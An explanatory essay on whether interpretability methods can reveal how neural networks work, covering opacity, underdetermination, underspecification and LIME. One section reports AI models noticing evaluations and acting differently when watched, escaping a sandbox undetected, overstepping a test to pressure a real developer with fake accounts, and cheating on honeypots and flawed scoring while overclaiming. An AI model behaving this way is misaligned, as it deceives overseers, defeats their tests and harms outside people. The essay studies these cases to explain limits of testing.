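# Whether explanation methods can make the inner design of neural networks transparent

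## What a network contains and what it would mean to see its design

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers. Scientists use such networks to improve breast cancer diagnosis and to monitor earthquakes, and the language models that write text and computer code are also networks. An automatic procedure called training, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers by adjusting them until the program's answers fit a set of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to understand networks by examining their internals, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The makers of a network know how they trained it and can measure how well it performs, but for the most part they cannot say how it reaches its answers.

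Interpretability research, also called explainable AI, tries to close this gap. Some of it produces post-hoc explanations, which are generated by a separate method after the network has made a decision. Another part, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the network's algorithm from the numbers inside it. At most, either could reveal the network's inner design: its parts, what each one does, and how they combine to produce its behaviour. A very small network is a good place to start because anyone can see all of this at once.

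### Layers, weights and training

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. The last layer gives the answer. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers, and each consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and another adjustable number called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. Training sets the bias too, so "weights" here includes it. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

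Without the fixed function in its hidden neurons, a stack of layers would be no more capable than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, recommends the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the default function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

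Training rests on an idea that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, worked out in the 1980s. The network computes an output for a training example, and the procedure compares that output with the correct one. It then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For a weight that connects neuron i to neuron j, the change is

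Δw = η · δⱼ · aᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation of the sending neuron, δⱼ is an error signal at the receiving neuron, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For a plain weighted-sum output, δ is the correct answer minus the actual one. A hidden neuron has no correct answer of its own, so the procedure calculates its δ from the error signals of the neurons it feeds, and in this way works backwards from the output to the first layer.

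The training examples therefore fix only what should come out at the end. They contain no instructions about what any hidden neuron should do.

### A network small enough to read

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and ask for an output of 1 when exactly one of them is on. A single weighted sum cannot manage this. The best it can do, measured by squared error, is to output 0.5 every time. Two hidden neurons are enough, as the solution in *Deep Feedforward Networks* shows:

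h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h1 counts how many inputs are on. The neuron h2 stays at zero unless both are on. The output is the count from h1, but if both inputs are on, the network subtracts two, which cancels the count.

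That sentence is a design-level account. It names the parts, says what each one does, and explains how together they produce the behaviour. It also lets us predict what would happen in untested cases. Switching off h2 (an ablation) should turn the network into a plain counter, right on three inputs and wrong on the fourth, where it will output 2. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, connects such accounts to what philosophers of science call mechanistic explanation. The investigator breaks the system's behaviour down into simpler operations, identifies the component that performs each one, and may then rebuild the whole as a model to see whether it behaves like the original.

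Suppose training had arrived at the same network, except that the output weight on h2 was −1. With both inputs on, the output is 2 − 1 = 1 when it should be 0, so δ = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on h2 moves by 0.1 × (−1) × 1, to −1.1. The weight on h1 also moves, by 0.1 × (−1) × 2, from 1 to 0.8. The output for this input improves to 0.5, but when only one input is on, the network now gives 0.8 instead of the correct 1 it gave before. Later examples will push the weight on h1 back up. The arithmetic does not refer to counting or cancelling. If a neuron ends up with a recognisable job, that is because the job happened to reduce the error. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that training would usually not find a solution with clean whole numbers like the one in the table.

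More than one design can produce this table. Rumelhart and colleagues show a network with a single hidden unit, which switches on only when both inputs are on and connects with a weight of −2 to an output that also receives the inputs directly. This network uses the same count-and-cancel idea with one fewer part. Another design adds the outputs of two neurons, one computing ReLU(x1 − x2) and the other ReLU(x2 − x1). One neuron detects the first input without the second, and the other detects the second without the first, so nothing is counted or cancelled. The results match the table on all four rows. But when both inputs are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the detecting network outputs 0. Someone with only black-box evidence, meaning inputs and outputs, who had tried only the four ordinary cases could not tell which network they had.

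### The transformer

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose standard form Barez and colleagues describe. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list is the start of the residual stream, a running total kept for each position in the text. Each layer reads the stream and adds the result of its computation to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after any layer equals the original list plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers can therefore ask what a single part contributed to the sum.

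Two kinds of component do the adding. One of them, attention, moves information between positions. Each attention module contains several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every position, each a short list of numbers. The more closely the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the second position's value the head copies to the first. For instance, a head that linked pronouns to nouns would give a high score to the match between "she" and an earlier name.

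The other kind of part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, works on each position separately. Like the tiny network above, it computes weighted sums, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and computes weighted sums again. It has far more neurons than that network, usually many more than there are numbers in the stream at one position. MLP layers often transform information already in the stream or supply stored facts.

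The engineers who build a language model have its full architecture and every weight, but they have no description like "count, then cancel" of how the trained network works. Individual neurons seldom provide one, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. This may happen because the network represents more features than it has neurons, a hypothesis called superposition.

### Withheld, or available and not understood

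People mean two different things when they call a neural network a black box. Sometimes they mean that the owner withholds the internals. A company may sell a model's answers while keeping its weights private, so outsiders can send inputs and read replies but cannot examine the weights or activations. Other times they mean that nobody understands the internals, even though anyone can look at them.

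In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside concealment and untrained readers' trouble with technical material to focus on opacity that "vexes skilled and knowledgeable creators and users". In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard describes this kind of opacity in neural networks. Every step between input and output is explicit, and in theory someone could print out the whole computation, but the printout would be too long and complicated for a person to understand.

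Secrecy and difficulty of understanding need different remedies. A contract, a law or a decision to publish can end secrecy at once and still leave the published weights as hard to understand as before. The tiny network locked in a safe is secret, but it would be easy to understand if someone opened the safe. Barez and colleagues note that studying a network's mechanisms requires access to its activations and the ability to intervene on them, and that outsiders often have neither. Most research on inner design therefore requires inside access, but that access does not replace the research.

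### Kinds of transparency

"Understanding a network" is itself ambiguous. Creel separates three things that a person might know about a computational system:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which inputs become outputs. For the tiny network this is "count, then cancel".
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm: here, that the −2 on h2 does the cancelling.
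- **Run transparency** is knowledge of one particular run, including the data and the hardware.

Any of these can be present without the others. Cosmologists had two software packages, CLASS and CAMB, for the same calculations, and coding errors were found only when a team compared their results. The mathematics was already clear, and the errors were in the code that implemented it. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, and reading the program would not reveal this.

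Creel observes that a person with a deep network's weights and an input image could in principle trace every neuron's response through the layers and predict the final classification. That person would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. They would know the learning algorithm but not the algorithm the network had learned.

Zachary Lipton divides transparency differently in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. This is narrower than Creel's functional transparency, which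 covers both the learning procedure and the learned algorithm. Lipton contrasts all three with post-hoc interpretation, which may be useful without revealing the mechanism.

Under these definitions, simple statistical models are not always more transparent than networks, though they are commonly ranked that way. A decision tree with enough branches is harder to step through than a compact network. Decomposability can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy, so its "intuitive" meaning depends on the other variables. And simulating a single case proves little. Creel points out that one path through a program, such as one that leads straight to an error message, may be easy to follow while the rest stays impenetrable.

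### Where the opacity comes from

Writers have blamed the opacity of neural networks on many of their properties. Søgaard tests five of these properties, after distinguishing two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights came from its training data. To test a property, Søgaard takes a model that people agree is transparent, such as a small decision tree or a small Naive Bayes classifier (which weighs each piece of evidence separately using simple probabilities), adds the property, and asks whether the model has become opaque.

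Søgaard argues that continuous numbers, nonlinearity and hidden units with no predefined meaning are not what makes neural networks opaque. Naive Bayes is easy to follow even though it works with probabilities, which are continuous. Small decision trees are also easy to follow, though they are nonlinear, and a ReLU resembles a tax that starts above a threshold. Hidden units seem the more plausible cause, but scientists often combine variables into new ones, as when they treat the product of volume and density as a single quantity, mass. The tiny network supports Søgaard's argument, since it has all three properties and takes a minute to understand.

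The remaining two do cause opacity. Size produces inference-opacity because nobody can follow a decision tree with millions of nested conditions, even though each condition is simple. Incremental training produces training-opacity. A network learns from small batches of examples in a random order, and unless training is guaranteed to converge on the same result, the final weights can depend on that order. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque if no one recorded the order. Søgaard also offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque, but concedes having no proof that size is the only cause.

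The verdict on size seems slightly too strong. If the counting network had a thousand inputs instead of two, all connected to h1 and h2 with weights of 1, and a ReLU on its output, it would have more than two thousand weights. It would still compute whether exactly one input is on, by the same method, and the same one-sentence explanation would still describe it. Size makes a network hard to understand when the network has no short description. Søgaard's discussion of remedies leans this way. It presents explanation as a kind of summary, in which a shorter account is easier to grasp but tends to be less faithful, and notes that much smaller models can often reproduce the behaviour of very large ones. Only research on a given network can settle how short a faithful description of it could be.

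### The level at which a design appears

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) helps identify what sort of description is missing. Dennett distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances, that a person might use to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer.

To predict a chess computer's move from the physical stance, one starts with the machine's physical state and uses the laws of nature to trace the effects of the electrical input until a move comes out. This would work in principle but be hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one works from what each part is for and assumes that it does its job. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine as a rational player with information and goals, and asks what the best move would be. The intentional stance suits an opponent, the design stance suits someone redesigning the machine, and the physical stance suits someone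 repairing it. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of his day were already too complex for their own designers to view from the design stance, so the practical way to predict them was to treat them as rational opponents. Such predictions fail wherever a program's design falls short of optimal play.

The design stance comes in levels. The smallest parts in a design for the chess computer might be transistors, or multipliers and dividers, or components that generate strategies and test their consequences. Engineers already have a neural network's design at the level of multiplication and addition, because they wrote that part themselves, but they lack a design at a higher level. A diagram must also carry information about functions to count as a design. Even a complete file of weights lacks that information, so it is a diagram but not a design.

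A network can have a design even though nobody drew it up. Dennett applies the design stance to plants, as when a gardener predicts how one will grow after pruning, and he allows that the functions in a design may be observed as well as intended. A more serious worry is that nothing guarantees a tidy middle level, because training rewards low error whether or not the result divides into parts with nameable jobs. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no words, and Creel likewise attributes part of the opacity to factors different in kind from anything people would recognise as reasons.

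### Adequate for a question and an audience

How much of the design someone needs to see depends on who is asking. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" may refer to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people trying to know something about it. Similarly, Rabiza writes that mechanisms have parts that are themselves mechanisms, and that practical needs and the interests of the people concerned determine where an explanation stops.

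It makes sense, then, to call an explanation adequate only in relation to a stated question and audience. An adequate explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that actually took place. It is complete enough that what it leaves out would not change the answer to the question. The audience can understand it, and they or someone acting for them can check it. Satisfying the audience is not a criterion, because an account can please its readers and be false. Creel describes one popular post-hoc method as wrapping "an ersatz explanation around the true functioning of the program", while granting that doctors may find it useful.

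Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a person whose loan application a network has turned down may want to strengthen the next application, or to contest a decision based on a false premise. A short statement of which facts counted against the application could serve both purposes without mentioning layers or weights, but it has to be faithful to the network's computation. If it cites income when the decision depended on the applicant's address, the applicant may try to fix the wrong problem.

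An engineer who has to repair a fault needs to know which part is responsible and how it connects to the rest. Creel gives the example of a medical system, where a step-by-step account of the processing would be useless to the doctors but valuable to the people who maintain the system. The engineer can tolerate technical language and large gaps, as long as the gaps are away from the fault. Changing the suspected part and seeing what happens is a good way to check the explanation. Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a clean repair. Barez and colleagues report that locating and confirming a mechanism does not automatically allow anyone to control the behaviour it produces.

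A supervisor, inside a company or in government, asks the most demanding question, which is whether a model hides dangerous behaviour. While the applicant and the engineer each start from something that has happened, the supervisor asks about things that may never have happened, on inputs nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues list this among the tasks that call for mechanistic analysis, because behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but can't establish that it lacks one.

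A last change to the tiny network shows how much these standards differ. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1 − 10), and add 100·h3 to the output. On all four ordinary inputs, h3 is zero, so "count, then cancel" still faithfully explains every ordinary decision, which is enough for an applicant affected by one of them. But when x1 = 11, h3 adds 100 to the output, and the explanation leaves out the only part the supervisor cares about. Anyone can spot the omission here by reading one more line, but in a network with billions of weights, the supervisor needs an account of the whole network or a good reason to think that whatever remains unexplained is harmless.

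## Why good performance does not show how a network works

Engineers usually judge a network by setting some examples aside during training, running the finished network on them and counting how many it gets right. A high score is good evidence that the network will do well on more examples of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about the inner design, because networks that work in different ways can get the same score. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several accounts equally well and so does not determine which is true.

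### From a score to a mechanism

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test covers a finite number of inputs, usually a tiny share of those the network could receive.
2. Networks with different mechanisms can give the same answers on every tested input.
3. Such networks may give different answers on other inputs.
4. A test score therefore does not identify the mechanism, and does not settle what the network will do on inputs unlike the tested ones.

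Even for small images, tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A 10-by-10-pixel image in which each pixel is black or white can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰. Testing a million of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than a millionth of the total.

The rest of this section uses two small networks as examples. The counting network from the previous section computes ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The detecting network computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), which is the absolute difference between the two inputs.

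| x1 | x2 | Counting network | Detecting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In this table, the two networks give different outputs only at (2, 0), where the total is 2. The counting network cancels the total to 0, while the detecting network outputs the gap, which is 2. Neither answer is wrong, because the task doesn't define a correct answer for an input of 2.

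Extra tests help only if they use inputs on which the two networks differ. The networks agree whenever one input is exactly 0 or exactly 1 and the other is anywhere from 0 to 1, so a tester could try a thousand such pairs without learning which network was which. A single test at (2, 0) would tell them apart, but the tester would need a reason to try it, and the obvious reason is having already thought of both mechanisms.

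Even that test does not rule out all the other candidates. The extra neuron h3 in the previous section stayed at zero until x1 passed 10. If we replace the 10 with the largest value of x1 in any finite list of tests, the altered network matches the original on every test in the list. So if x1 can exceed the largest tested value, no finite list of tests can narrow the candidates to one.

This construction proves that rival mechanisms exist, but not that training would ever produce one. Scientists face the same problem when they draw a curve through a set of measurements, since infinitely many curves fit, and they choose among them partly by preferring simple ones. If training strongly favoured one simple mechanism for each task, a high score would be decent evidence for that mechanism. So how much this argument matters in practice depends on what trained networks are like.

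### Different weights, same function

Two files of weights can look nothing alike and still describe the same computation, so comparing trained networks requires knowing which differences matter. In the counting network, doubling the weights that feed h1 and halving the weight that leads out of it does not change the output. With one input on, h1 has an activation of 2 instead of 1, and the output weight of 0.5 brings its contribution back to 1. This works for every input because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z), and any positive number would work in place of 2. Swapping h1 and h2, together with their connections, also leaves the output unchanged. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and they all compute the same function.

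*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such changes in general terms by grouping internal representations that yield the same outputs. The groups are large if their members only have to match in what an observer sees, and smaller if they also have to match when someone intervenes.

Someone who can switch off individual neurons can tell the two small networks apart even on an input where their outputs are identical. Both networks output 0 at (1, 1). Switching off h2 raises the counting network's output to 2, but switching off either neuron in the detecting network leaves its output at 0, because both neurons were already inactive.

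### Retraining with a different random seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for rival solutions in working systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out examples, which engineers take from the same source as the training data but keep back for testing.

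D'Amour and colleagues begin with a simple epidemic model that has two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate β and the average number of days a person stays infectious, D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, and early data can be used to estimate only this difference. If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the data, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But each patient initially infects 3 others (β × D) with the first pair of values and only 1.4 with the second. The share of the population ill at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R is β × D, which gives about 30% in the first case and under 5% in the second. In the researchers' simulation, two forecasts that fit the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started, which was chosen arbitrarily.

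The data here were sound, which distinguishes this problem from the more familiar one of a network learning a bad habit from flawed training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Using the ink would help any network trained on those pictures to classify them, so identically trained networks should share the fault, whereas underspecification should give them different faults.

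In an example closer to practice, D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank data to build 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur together so often that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection of these stand-ins. The models performed about equally well on British participants whose data had not been used to fit them. Their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British, and a model's rank in one group was a poor guide to its rank in the other (a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

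These were linear models, with no hidden layers. For deep networks, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the usual test, with a spread of about a tenth of a percentage point. Thirty copies of a larger classifier scored around 86.2%, with an equally small spread. Within each group, the scores gave little reason to choose one copy over another.

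The researchers then gave such sets of networks stress tests, which check a specific requirement that the ordinary score does not measure. Some stress tests compare results between groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others change the conditions, for instance by adding noise to photographs. Still others alter one detail that should not affect the answer and check whether the answer changes. Networks with nearly equal scores performed differently on these tests in every area the team studied: image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, though the evidence was more obvious in some cases than in others.

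They also mathematically analyzed a simplified network whose first layer of weights is random and stays fixed. Two such networks with independent random weights have nearly the same error on ordinary data, but a small shift of the inputs can roughly triple the error of one while barely affecting the other.

This is good evidence that training produces rival solutions. There are probably more than it shows, since changing the seed reaches only a few of the possible ones. But the evidence is about behaviour, and although two networks that answer a stress test differently must compute different functions, the test alone does not show how either network works.

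### Networks that agree and differ inside

Modular addition is simple enough that researchers can study how a network does it. Numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a "clock" with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had found a network that did modular addition by adding angles. Some of the new networks used that method, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle, a method the paper calls the Pizza. A few used several methods at once. Small changes to the architecture or the starting weights could change which method a network learned.

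In this example, testing every possible input would establish what a network answers but not how it computes the answer. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so a tester could ask them all. But a Clock network and a Pizza network can both answer every one correctly, in which case the tester could not tell them apart by their answers.

A network's outputs can still carry more information than its performance score. These networks give every possible answer a number and pick the highest. In Pizza networks, the correct answer's lead over the others depends strongly on how far apart the two inputs are, while in Clock networks it hardly does. Zhong and colleagues could use this pattern to tell the methods apart because they had already worked out both and knew how each would affect the outputs.

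Both methods for modular addition are tidy, whereas Kumar and colleagues' *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts orderly networks with disorderly ones. Each network draws a single picture by taking a position on the canvas as input and giving the colour at that point as output. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used the usual method, reducing error step by step, to train others to reproduce the same pictures. Each neuron's activations across the canvas also form a picture, which shows what that neuron contributes.

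The bred and trained networks produced matching outputs but worked differently inside. In the bred network that produced a picture of a skull, changing one weight could alter a meaningful part of the image, such as the mouth. Changing a weight in its trained counterpart tended to distort the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts. The paper's hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are fractured, with information about one thing split between several places, and entangled, with things that ought to be independent affecting each other.

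The comparison is very clean evidence for the argument about scores, but extending it to large models is more speculative. It covers only a handful of pictures, and the bred networks had an unusual history, in which people with an eye for promising shapes selected them over many rounds. Nobody can tell from a network that draws a skull whether a language model is fractured in the same sense.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has learned the law behind it. They simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further on a related task, predicting the force on a planet. A network that already relied on Newton's law of gravitation should learn this task easily,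 since the law gives the force directly from the masses and the distance.

The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and the formula it found for the network's forces was not Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems. Someone can predict where a planet will be without knowing the forces on it. If a planet moves round a circle by 10 degrees a day, it will have moved 90 degrees after nine days. This shortcut and Newton's law give different predictions only when something changes, for example when the star loses half its mass.

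This evidence is indirect, because further training shows only what a network readily applies to a new task. The network might contain the law in some form that the extra training did not use. Still, the case shows that a network can make near-perfect predictions without having a usable version of the law.

### When a model can recognise the test

The extra neuron that activates only when x1 exceeds the largest tested value was a contrived example, but something similar can arise more naturally in language models. A test may differ from real use in its wording, its neatness or its unusually easy opportunities to misbehave. A model that detects the difference can behave one way during tests and another way afterwards.

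The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examines new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, describes the institute's findings on monitorability, the extent to which overseers can catch a model when it does something undesirable. The institute found that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

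According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

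The 96% measures how often the model raised the possibility of a test, but doesn't show how often it could tell a test from ordinary use. A model that always suspected a test, even in ordinary use, would have no reason to behave differently in the two. Test recognition undermines a test only if the model can tell the two apart and changes its behavior as a result.

Another AISI experiment examined how much outward behaviour can conceal. Models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of them. AISI was testing a pre-release version with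 its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

A dispute over an earlier model is an example of underdetermination. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards off and a working internet connection, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Either better training or a better ability to notice the test would explain the improvement. Both explanations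 fit the test results, but they lead to different expectations about how the models will behave after release.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for evidence that they recognise when they are being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge then scores whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the scoring threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) argues that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or size, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust the test results.

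*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that estimates how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. The test was a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

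peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of honeypots, where it cheated about 10% of the time, a third of the rate of the next most honest model. On its own that would look like a large gain in honesty. But on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring, Fable 5.2 did exploit them, and peralice's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as much as the next model did. A low honeypot score may come from honesty or from skill at spotting honeypots. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also told the model outright that this was a test, so the drop from 34% to 7% measures its response to being told, which need not match its response to a suspicion of its own.

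### Reliability without understanding

Many people would say that if a network is right often enough, we can use it without knowing how it works. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends this view for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain how lithium steadies patients' moods. Careful trials justified both treatments. Medical theories about mechanisms have often been incomplete or wrong, so London thinks it is a mistake to give up accuracy for an explanation.

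In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) propose a general theory called computational reliabilism. In philosophy, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They apply this view to computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step. A user may trust the results if the process is reliable, and four things can show that it is: checks of the program and of its results against known cases, agreement between different models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

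Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes 32 networks that researchers trained to predict the weather with almost no input from weather science. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, and later networks have done better than conventional models. Beisbart asks whether such a network helps scientists understand the weather. To understand why something happened, a person needs a correct explanation, good grounds for accepting it and some ability to reason with it. A network could contain an explanation, but scientists typically do not know whether it does. Its forecast gives them good reason to believe that it will rain tomorrow, which is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, but the network alone gives them no explanation of why it will rain.

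The value of a good record depends partly on its length. If a system fails with probability p on each case, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 independent cases without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This calculation does not require knowing how the system works, but it assumes that future cases will resemble past ones and that somebody would have noticed a failure. Weather forecasters largely meet both conditions, since anyone can compare a forecast with the next day's weather. A hospital that follows up its patients may also meet them, until it buys a new scanner or starts treating a different population.

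Rare failures are hard to rule out by observing performance, even when conditions are stable. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in a million cases takes about three million observed cases without one. For some harms, nobody can collect that many cases, and even one failure would be too harmful to accept for the sake of the information.

Even a long record of good performance does not show how well a system will work in new conditions. The genetic models of D'Amour and colleagues performed well on British participants, but those results gave almost no indication of which models would work elsewhere. When the new setting is foreseeable and time allows, a user who does not know how a system works can sensibly test it there before relying on it, as a drug company runs a new trial before selling a medicine for children. Understanding the mechanism can reveal problems earlier. Someone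 who knows that a skin-cancer network relies on ink marks can predict trouble on unmarked skin without a trial.

Strategic behaviour makes the calculation unreliable for a different reason. Suppose every test were as easy to recognise as one containing the line that peralice added. Ten thousand runs would give a very precise estimate of 7%, but the rate of cheating without the line would still be 34%, and more testing would not correct the error. Aspirin trials do not have this problem, because a drug does not act differently when it is being tested.

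A reliabilist can answer that a process whose failures depend on who is watching was never reliable, and that reliabilism requires more than a good score. Testers can vary the signs that a model is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, much as peralice did. This is useful, but it covers only the signs that testers think of, and a model may respond to others. Expert knowledge, the last of Durán and Formanek's four supports, would help most. But while the people who write a simulation know which equations they put into it, those who train a network have no comparable knowledge of what it learned, unless someone can recover it from the network itself.

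## Explanations given after a decision

The most widely used explanation methods are post-hoc. They try to identify which parts of the input a decision depended on, rather than recover what the network has learned. Many need only a system's inputs and outputs, so people can use them on almost any system.

Two simple lending rules make it easier to see what each method measures. Both use two facts about an applicant, a steady income (x1) and a clean repayment record (x2), each coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The AND rule approves only applicants with both, while the OR rule approves anyone with at least one. Both rules approve an applicant who has a steady income and a clean record, but losing just one of them would reverse the decision under AND and not under OR. A good explanation of the approval should show this difference.

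### Local surrogate models

A network may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. LIME, a method from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), relies on this. It fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the network's behaviour near the case in question:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph.
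2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the outputs, so that errors on close copies count most. The coefficients of this sum are the explanation.

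Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a program that classified newsgroup messages as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. The problem could not be seen from the accuracy score, but the explanation made it obvious.

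There are only four possible copies under the lending rules: both facts present, either one missing, or both missing. If all four have equal weight, the best-fitting sum gives each fact a coefficient of 0.5 under both AND and OR. If each missing fact cuts a copy's weight to a tenth, the coefficients become 0.91 under AND and 0.09 under OR. In general, if each missing fact multiplies the weight by w, the coefficients are 1/(1 + w) under AND and w/(1 + w) under OR. Whether LIME reveals the difference between the rules therefore depends on σ, which the user chooses and which is unrelated to how the network works.

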